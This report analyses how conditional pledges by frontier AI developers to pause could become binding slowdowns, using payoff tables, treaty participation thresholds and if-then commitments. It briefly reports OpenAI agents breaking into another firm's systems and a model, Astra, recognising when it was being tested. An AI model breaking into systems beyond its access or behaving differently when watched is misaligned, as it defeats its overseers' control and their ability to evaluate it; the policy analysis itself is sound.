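# Mechanisms for Turning Conditional Willingness to Pause AI into a Binding Mutual Slowdown

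## Why "we would pause if the others did" does not produce a pause

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are among the few frontier developers, companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. During 2026, senior people at all five said, or signed a statement saying, that AI development may have to go slower than it could. Some added that they would back a pause, or expected to join one, if their rivals did the same. This is conditional willingness, a stated readiness to pause or slow down if named others do too. Proposals for turning it into a slowdown that binds everyone include treaties that take effect once enough states have joined, contracts among companies, and limits on computing power.

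A pause temporarily stops a defined kind of AI development, while pacing only limits its speed. Much of the worry behind both ideas concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors. In Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. They also reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, while people still chose which problems to work on. They fear that rare faults in a model's behaviour could compound as each generation builds the next, until people lose control of the systems.

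### What the companies have said

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that takes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. This is a weak commitment, because the question assumed the other companies' willingness, which is the hard part, and he said only that he would argue for a pause. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that AI leaders at Davos thought a slower pace would probably be better for everyone.

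A month later, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone."

The June post contains the offer that accompanies this refusal, subject to two conditions. First, developers would need systems to verify that others around the world had really stopped or slowed. Second, other developers at or near the frontier would have to verifiably slow down or pause too. If both conditions were met, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". The company committed to helping build the verification systems. But "we expect" is a forecast of its own conduct, which it can revise,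 and it did not say which rivals, or how many, would have to slow down or pause.

On July 28, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

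That restraint made the letter easy to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that because the drafters separated preparation from action, people who think it is too early to slow down could still sign. Comments from two signers, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, support him. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, with OpenAI referring to a need that may arise "at some point in the future".

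By September the language was more urgent. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported that after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all said that AI development needs to slow down. Amodei set out four levels of international agreement, from the most feasible to the hardest: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing of models before release; a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement; and full pacing or a pause. Altman agreed about pacing but insisted that it does not mean stopping and that progress will remain rapid. The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to without waiting for others was giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, which lets them observe its pace but does not slow it. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

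These statements became more common between January and September, but none of them obliges a company to stop. OpenAI did halt some training after its agents broke into another firm's systems in July, but it did so for its own reasons.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose developers A and B each sincerely declare, "I will pause if you do." Both keep their word whether they both pause or both race, so the declarations alone do not ensure a pause.

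What would bring about a mutual pause depends on what each developer wants. Game theorists distinguish two cases that can sound alike in public statements. In the tables below, each developer chooses to pause or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers are illustrative.

The first case is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
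| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paused.

The second case is the assurance game, in which each party prefers joint restraint to racing but restrains itself only if it expects the others to:

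| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that racing against a rival that has paused now brings 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the winner would have a system it cannot control. If both pause, neither gains by racing, so a mutual pause is stable. Unfortunately, mutual racing is also stable, because whoever pauses alone drops from 2 to 0.

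Whether A pauses or races depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause. Let *p* be A's estimate of that probability. Pausing gives A 4*p* on average, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so pausing is the better bet only when *p* is above two-thirds. If A sincerely wants to pause but puts the chance that B will at 60%, A races. More rivals make this worse. With five developers, any one of whom can spoil the pause for the rest, each has to count on four others. If each of those four is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 66%, just under the two-thirds threshold.

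Talk does not raise *p* much, even here. A developer that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and only 2 if its rival races, so it too wants the rival to believe it will pause. Since developers have the same reason to say "we would pause if the others did" whether or not they mean it, a careful rival gives the statement little weight.

An assurance device, such as a contract that binds nobody until everybody has signed or an inspection system that lets A see that B has stopped, solves this problem by making A more confident that B will pause. Once *p* is high enough, each developer wants to pause, so no threat of punishment is needed. The same device fails in the prisoner's dilemma because A, even when certain that B will pause, gets 5 from racing and only 4 from pausing.

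The prisoner's dilemma therefore also calls for a penalty. The expected penalty for racing, *c*, is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Racing against a paused rival is now worth 5 − *c*, and racing against a racing rival is worth 2 − *c*. Once *c* exceeds 1, racing alone is worth less than pausing together, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which both sides may still race if each doubts that the other will pause. Once *c* exceeds 2, pausing is better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the punishment must exceed 2 to reach the first threshold and 4 to reach the second.

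### Which table are the developers in?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* justifies the label in its headline by saying that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, while a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. This is true in both tables. The tables differ in how much a developer gains by continuing to race after the others have verifiably stopped, and the evidence on that is mixed.

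Some of the evidence favours the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States and China both have rational grounds to keep building, given the economic and military value at stake, "absent very strong evidence of danger". Such evidence could change the payoff from racing alone, because a developer convinced that a lone racer would lose control of its creation has no reason to want to be one. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Someone who believes that faces the payoffs in the second table.

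Recursive self-improvement raises the payoff from racing while the other developer pauses, because a lead that compounds is worth more than one rivals can close in a few months. It also lowers that payoff, because a system that rewrites itself is harder to control. Two developers looking at the same facts could reasonably estimate the payoff at 5 and 3. The 5 alone is enough to prevent a pause, because the developer with that estimate will race whatever the other does, and the other will race too if it suspects this.

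The public record doesn't show which developers would keep an agreement to pause. A developer that says it would pause if the others did gives up nothing until they do, and saying so can benefit it. Nolan noted that Anthropic's June post came a week after the company confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals, which it denies. None of this proves bad faith, but it does mean that a prudent designer would build in penalties from the start. Without them, assurance that the others are pausing would not hold an agreement together among developers inclined to break it. Penalties do little harm to developers who would have kept the agreement anyway, provided that inspectors do not accuse the innocent.

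In one respect, pacing is easier to arrange than a pause. In the Los Angeles Times report, Amodei argues for a speed limit on the grounds that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and may add a lot of safety. If so, a developer that slows down alone loses less than one that pauses alone. Raising the payoff for that outcome in the assurance game from 0 to 1, with the other payoffs unchanged, lowers the confidence a developer needs that others will hold back from two-thirds to one-half.

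### The excuse that competition leaves no choice

Kaplan's reason for not stopping alone resembles two criminal defenses: duress, for someone who commits a crime under threat, and necessity, for someone who breaks the law to avert a greater harm. Under the safe-avenue-of-escape condition, neither defense succeeds if the person had a reasonable way out. A man ordered to rob a bank cannot say he had to do it if he was first left alone for an hour in a police station. By analogy, a developer that does something dangerous because its rivals would otherwise do it first has an excuse only while it has no reasonable way out of the race. A developer that stops alone gets the 0 in the tables, so it needs a coordinated escape, one that works only if enough competitors take it together. If a working device for this were available and the developer turned it down, its claim that it had no choice would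 be hard to believe, particularly if it had said it would stop if the others did.

### Five questions for any device

A device counts as a way out only if it settles matters that the statements of 2026 mostly left open.

1. Who must join? Anthropic wants several well-resourced developers in several countries. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everyone, and would do it behind an antitrust waiver.

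2. What triggers the pause? It could be a date, an amount of computing power, a capability that a test reveals, or a decision by some appointed body. Altman has spoken of pacing "as the models get more capable", according to Axios, which leaves the moment to whoever is judging.

3. Who checks? Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, Anthropic concedes, and their inputs have many ordinary uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Evaluators with desks inside the companies are a start, although Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, in the Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran, said that such audits remain "company-controlled" until the companies' commitments are firm and public.

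4. What happens to a cheat? Anthropic asked who would adjudicate and proposed no penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma this question cannot wait, and the answer depends on the quality of the checking, since a punishment deters only in proportion to the chance of getting caught.

5. What ends the pause? A developer that suspects a temporary stop will become permanent has good reason not to enter it, and one of the OpenAI employees who signed the July letter promised in the same breath to fight any pause that lasts forever. A release date that everyone knows in advance creates trouble of its own, because each party will want to be ready to sprint on the morning after, and some will start getting ready early.

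## Treaties that take effect once enough states have joined

A government can bind a company without its consent, which no frontier developer can do. If OpenAI and Anthropic signed a pause, a third firm could hire some of their researchers, rent chips and continue training, and the two signers could not stop it. A government can outlaw the training run, send inspectors and prosecute violators. It can also give orders to its own military laboratories, which a contract between companies cannot bind. People who hold that only states can bind everyone start from this difference in power.

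Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond a single country in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until someone knows how to build it safely. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. The two countries would therefore have to bring in everyone else or hold them back, and states have the tools to do that, such as export controls and sanctions.

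Proposals that start with agreements between companies also involve governments. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits among themselves, but he concedes that some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Korea Times' opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) starts with pledges between laboratories and ends with binding rules and an international enforcement body.

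States, much like the developers, have nobody above them to enforce a bargain. Treaty drafters' standard device for this is an entry-into-force clause, which sets a participation threshold, the number or kind of parties that must join before the treaty binds anyone. A state can then ratify early without being bound before enough others have ratified too.

### Three clauses and their record

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Iceland's ratification in 2002 met the first condition. The second was harder to meet because the United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and President George W. Bush had refused to ratify. The remaining industrialised countries could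 not reach 55% without Russia, which accounted for about 17%. The emissions threshold therefore gave Russia bargaining power, although it also protected early ratifiers from being bound before enough others had joined. Russia ratified in late 2004, some months after the European Union had settled terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

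The Paris Agreement of 2015 set the same two thresholds, 55 states and 55% of emissions, but counted the emissions of the whole world. China and the United States, which together produced about 38%, both joined in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. This happened quickly partly because the agreement requires so little of states, which choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

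The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a cautionary case because it cannot take effect until all 44 states on a fixed list ratify it. The list covers states that had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. India objected to being listed and never signed. The United States and China signed but did not ratify. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 missing. The treaty is therefore not in force, although more than 170 states have ratified it. Nuclear testing has still become very rare (North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998), and the treaty's monitoring network already operates, but the ban does not legally bind the states that ratified it.

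For AI, a clause modeled on Kyoto or Paris would have to measure something other than emissions, and computing capacity is the obvious candidate. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. With a threshold of 55%, the United States and many small states could bring the treaty into force without China, which would defeat the purpose. China's membership becomes necessary only with a threshold above about 85%, and then either country could block the treaty. That seems unavoidable, but it is much better than letting any of 44 states block it, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does.

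### Five states and a threshold

An example with five identical states shows what a threshold can and cannot do. Each state that joins loses 5 by restraining itself, and its restraint gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 2. If *k* states join, each of them ends up with 2*k* − 5, and each state that stays out ends up with 2*k*.

| States that join | Each joiner gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
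|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 25 |

A state that joins gives up 5 and gets back only 2 of the benefit it creates, so it loses 3 by joining, whatever the others do. Without a threshold, this is a five-player prisoner's dilemma in which no state joins, even though each would gain 5 if all of them did.

Now suppose the treaty binds only while at least three states belong to it. With exactly three members, each gets 1. A member that left would end the treaty and get 0, so all three stay. Neither of the two outsiders wants to join, since its payoff would fall from 6 to 3. The arrangement is stable but unfair, because the three states that restrain themselves get 1 each while the two that don't get 6 each. Every state would rather be an outsider, so talks can stall while each waits for others to join.

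A threshold of five removes the free riders, because each state gets 5 if all five join and 0 if any refuses. But a single refusal for any reason, including a hostile parliament or a change of government, blocks the treaty. If each state independently has a 90% chance of ratifying, all five do so only 59% of the time. That still gives a higher expected total payoff, 14.8 against 10.9 for a treaty among three chosen states, which all ratify 73% of the time. The three-state treaty does better once each state's chance of ratifying drops below about 77%. That cutoff is higher if an outsider can replace a state that refuses.

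The economist Scott Barrett set out the general theory in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, once the remaining members have adjusted to do what is then best for them. That adjustment weakens the threshold of five. If one state refuses to join, the other four could abandon the treaty and get 0, as the clause requires, or draft a new one without the refuser and get 3 each. They would surely draft the new treaty, so the refuser can expect to collect 8. With a threshold of three, the threat to abandon the treaty is believable, because if one of the three refused, the other two would lose 1 each by carrying on.

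Barrett's main finding is that agreements attract many members mostly when there is little to gain from them. In the example, if the benefit per joiner falls from 2 to 1.1, no group smaller than five breaks even, so all five states join, but each gains only 0.5. If the benefit rises to 4, two states can break even by themselves, so the other three stay out, and the five states together gain 30 out of a possible 75.

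Whether this applies to AI depends on whether restraint adds up the way emission cuts do. If three of five states cut their carbon emissions, those cuts help whatever the other two do. But if Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, restraint by three of five capable states mostly gives the other two the lead. Outsiders then get no safe benefit of 6, and members can credibly threaten to abandon a partial treaty because it is worth so little. A government that shares the fear of superintelligence should therefore be less tempted to hold out. If a government does not share it, the treaty fails altogether, whereas a climate treaty would only do less good.

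The example also assumed that the treaty lapses when membership falls below the threshold, which real treaties usually do not. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty stays in force if its membership falls below the number required for it to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. The Kyoto Protocol continued to bind its other parties after Canada withdrew. Without a lapse, a state that quits a three-member treaty gets 4 instead of 1 for as long as the other two stay. A threshold therefore helps bring states in, but drafters who also want it to keep them in have to write the lapse into the treaty.

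### Making it expensive to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, directly targeted the advantage of staying outside the treaty. It needed only eleven ratifications, covering two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, and took effect on schedule in January 1989. Members then had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out lost its trade with the main markets. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries with the cost of complying, and China and India joined soon afterwards. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

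The five-state example shows why this works. Suppose each outsider loses an amount *t* while the treaty is in force. With three members, an outsider gets 6 − *t* by staying out and 3 by joining. With four members, the last outsider gets 8 − *t* by staying out and 5 by joining. If *t* is above 3, both join. All five states then get 5 each, and because the threshold is only three, no single state could have blocked the treaty. Combining a low threshold with losses for outsiders does better than either threshold did alone.

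Chips could play this part for AI, since only a few companies can make the best ones. Scher and colleagues propose denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, while giving members security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. There are two reasons to expect this to achieve less than the Montreal Protocol did. First, industry found affordable substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, but nobody has a substitute for frontier AI. Second, the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Amodei wants to keep and tighten those restrictions while the two countries negotiate. If the restrictions apply whether or not China joins, they give it no reason to join. Offering to lift them would give it a reason, but would also let it acquire chips it could use if it later broke the agreement.

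### Conditions on membership and conditions on danger

A participation threshold is a condition on membership. It brings an agreement into force once enough states have joined. Some drafts instead use a condition on danger, which starts a pause when somebody finds that AI has become too risky. A treaty might be in force for years without a pause because no model has triggered one, or a model might be plainly dangerous while the treaty is still two ratifications short. Company leaders have offered both kinds of condition. Hassabis answered a question about what he would do if the other companies were willing, which concerns membership. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, a promise that depends on danger and does not mention rivals.

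The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is conditional in the second sense. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, proposes that governments set a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a model needs close oversight. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would specify and revise the threshold. They would evaluate each model above it at intervals during development, with partial or full access to its inner workings, and could require the developer to show that its risks stay below a stated level. If they judged the risk of loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that the model's development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the group thinks it would be effective only if the United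 States and China both joined.

This appeals to a government that thinks the alarm is exaggerated, because it can join and expect never to pause. But it doesn't prevent free riding. If the five states think there is a 40% chance that a pause will ever start, every number in the table is multiplied by 0.4, and a state that joins alone still loses. The finding of danger may itself help, because it would move the two governments closer to the assurance game if American and Chinese testers both reached it.

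Much then depends on the testers. The institutes are national bodies, and the Observatory leaves enforcement to the states, so Washington would have to accept a Chinese finding against an American model before anything stopped. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In November the British institute told the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them, but that this remained "highly uncertain".

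Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that caps the size of training runs from the start, without waiting for a finding, and restricts research that would lead to superintelligence or weaken the checks on compliance. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which is much more intrusive.

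Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement and can admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Keeping the council small lets it change the rules quickly, for example as AI training methods improve. The coalition also tries to sign up every other country. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all to join once the two leaders have agreed, some out of concern about the risk and some because the coalition offers benefits and applies pressure. If a country outside the agreement works towards superintelligence anyway, members begin with diplomacy and sanctions and may escalate to disrupting the project. Countries without a council seat may reasonably dislike these terms. Cohere's Gomez made the same complaint about Amodei's plan, though he was objecting to control by a few companies rather than two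 governments.

The report admits that the political will for this does not exist. It proposes to get there in stages, beginning with transparency and other confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions as governments become more willing. Arms control has often developed this way. In the example, the early stages reduce what a state gives up by joining to well below 5, and they let each state watch how the others behave before it risks more. But this approach takes time, and the report points out that chips meanwhile spread and become harder to track.

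### Leaving

A government deciding whether to join will want to know how the agreement ends. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. As evidence, they suggest several years of success in alignment research (the study of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), expert consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They would also want a single cautious, globally monitored project to carry out the development.

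Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to Paris and found none that specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their drafters dealt mainly with the dissatisfied state that wants to leave early. If a treaty has no exit terms, the Vienna Convention generally bars a party from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks the most likely case would be a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

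For that case he recommends a withdrawal right with four months' notice. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he reasons that members who learn an outsider has begun one could leave in time to stay ahead. This notice period is shorter than about 70% of those in a sample of 86 agreements. The right makes joining less frightening, since a state that comes to regret the treaty can leave. But if the most advanced member leaves, the others get only four months' warning. Finke reports that American models run about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the United States withdrew, four months might not be enough for China to catch up.

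Ending the pause for everyone is harder. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it encourages everyone to prepare to resume development the day after. A council of experts could better judge when to end the pause, but it might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the governments that appointed it, and companies with money at stake would try to satisfy its tests only on paper. Finke proposes combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and a new organisation founded at its start would then specify the conditions for developing AI safely. Governments would know the terms of the first period when they joined but not those of the second, which is perhaps the most anyone can offer while the science is unsettled.

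### What governments have on the table

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes four levels of international agreement. The lowest, a ban on a few dangerous uses, would require far less than any of these drafts. The difficulty starts at the third, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped missile numbers in the 1970s. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. In November Amodei suggested that American law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Inspectors could check this wait more easily than a rate of progress, although they would still need to be inside the company.

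Amodei seems doubtful about his own top level, a full pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that in the same November essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get there first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that this reads as an objection to America pausing without China, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone who matters. The request is fair, because a participation threshold is meant to remove the worry Amodei gives.

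On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at the summit he will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, its four parts would be human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, assessment by independent experts, and public benefit. None of these is a pause, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan notes in *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* that the plan does not aim to stop development and is still a British proposal, not a binding agreement. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

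The compact's form is still undecided. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's reporting, says that Burnham needs American and Chinese approval, and quotes an unnamed senior figure who favours something close to a coalition of the willing. Such a compact would take effect with few members and leave important states outside. It could work for shared testing standards, which are useful even among a few countries, but not for a slowdown if the United States and China stayed out. President Trump has dismissed the need for any guardrail beyond a strong and smart president.

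The United States and China are at least talking. In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Before the two presidents met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, urged them to put pacing on the agenda. They agreed to less. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. China's State Council also announced the dialogue and the channel, but called the technology AI. Neither passage mentions a limit, a pause or a threshold. The White House did not say when the channel would start or which incidents would justify using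 it, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as under way. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

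A blog post, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, suggests that a treaty is the wrong model. It describes a president who learns that humanity may be about to lose control permanently and must quickly find out whether the companies can slow down and whether Beijing would too. That would resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis more than the negotiation of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. An agreement that took seven years to enter into force, as Kyoto did, would not help such a president. A channel for sharing incident reports might, but Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

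## If-then commitments: pausing when a model shows a dangerous capability

A president facing such a crisis would have an easier task if the companies had already agreed on what would make them stop. If-then commitments are meant to settle this in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. In the general form, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deploying or developing the model if those safeguards are not ready.

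Like the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, such a promise can attract people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, since a sceptic gives up little more than the cost of running tests. A sceptic gives up much more under a pause that starts on a fixed date, because it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones. A fixed-date pause may also come at the wrong time. If governments and companies will tolerate only one year's pause, they would do better to spend it studying a model that has alarmed them than waiting for one to appear.

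The MIRI researchers object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. An if-then commitment can work without that prediction, but only if a test detects the capability in time.

### One promise in four parts

The dangerous capability in Karnofsky's worked example is expert advice on weapons. The promise takes effect if a model can guide a malicious person, and answer their questions, well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky calls this the tripwire. He notes that whether the promise is worth making depends on which weapons count as catastrophically damaging.

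In the ideal test, researchers would give talented novices the model, some money, time and basic equipment, but no help from a human expert, and ask them to make and release a weapon, while a control group tried without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because it might produce real weapons. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks that are similarly difficult but use a harmless microbe, though these are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see where the advice helps most, and build automatic tests from the transcripts. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

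Answering such questions is much easier than guiding someone through building a weapon. A model that does badly on them is therefore probably not dangerous in this way, but a good score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Once models improve enough to pass the easy tests, the developer must rely on the slow, expensive ones. Karnofsky suggests adding a buffer by having the promise take effect when tests show the capability is near. This makes a late pause less likely and an unnecessary one more likely, so the sceptic gives up somewhat more than the cost of testing.

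Tests can also give the wrong result. A model may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, so testers have to try hard to bring out its best performance. It may also do well only because it memorised similar problems. More recently, models have become able to recognise tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, researchers who examined OpenAI's model Astra in 2026 found that it could tell it was in a test around half the time. They told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A promise to pause when a test finds danger doesn't cover this case, because the test was inconclusive. A stricter promise would treat an inconclusive result as a failure.

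The required safeguards in Karnofsky's example cover both use and storage. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The storage safeguard is needed because anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. To check the safeguard on use, a team of specialists tries to get weapons advice from the model and certifies the safeguard only if they fail.

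If the developer lacks these safeguards, it must not deploy the model or even keep it. Few companies would willingly delete a finished model, so in practice the promise probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear. The promise includes a release condition, which ends the pause once the safeguards work. But Karnofsky says there is no guarantee that anyone will find a way by any particular date to make models reliably refuse harmful requests. The pause might then last for years, and the developer would be under growing pressure to decide that its safeguards were reliable enough.

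### When one developer's failed test stops the others

Karnofsky's example does not mention rivals. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B and needs four months to build the safeguards. If only A has promised to pause, B passes it after three months. If both have promised to stop at the same capability, B also stops when it gets there, and it can pass A only by finishing its own safeguards sooner. Karnofsky hopes for this kind of competition, in which companies have to get better at safety to move ahead. Two promises can therefore protect the leader even though neither refers to the other company, provided they use the same threshold and equally difficult tests.

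Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, go further and make one developer's discovery a reason for the others to stop at once. In the example, B would stop when A does, so A would keep its three-month lead and B would not spend those months approaching the same danger. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or manipulating people.
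2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are already public, so participants would have to keep their frontier models on their own servers.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from the developer, from a public announcement or from a third party. They also stop developing and deploying similar models, restrict access to those they have deployed and stop publishing related research.
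4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Participating developers all pause each time one of their models shows a dangerous capability, so the industry might pause repeatedly. A developer also has less reason to hide a bad result than if it had promised to pause alone, because admitting the result no longer lets rivals get ahead.

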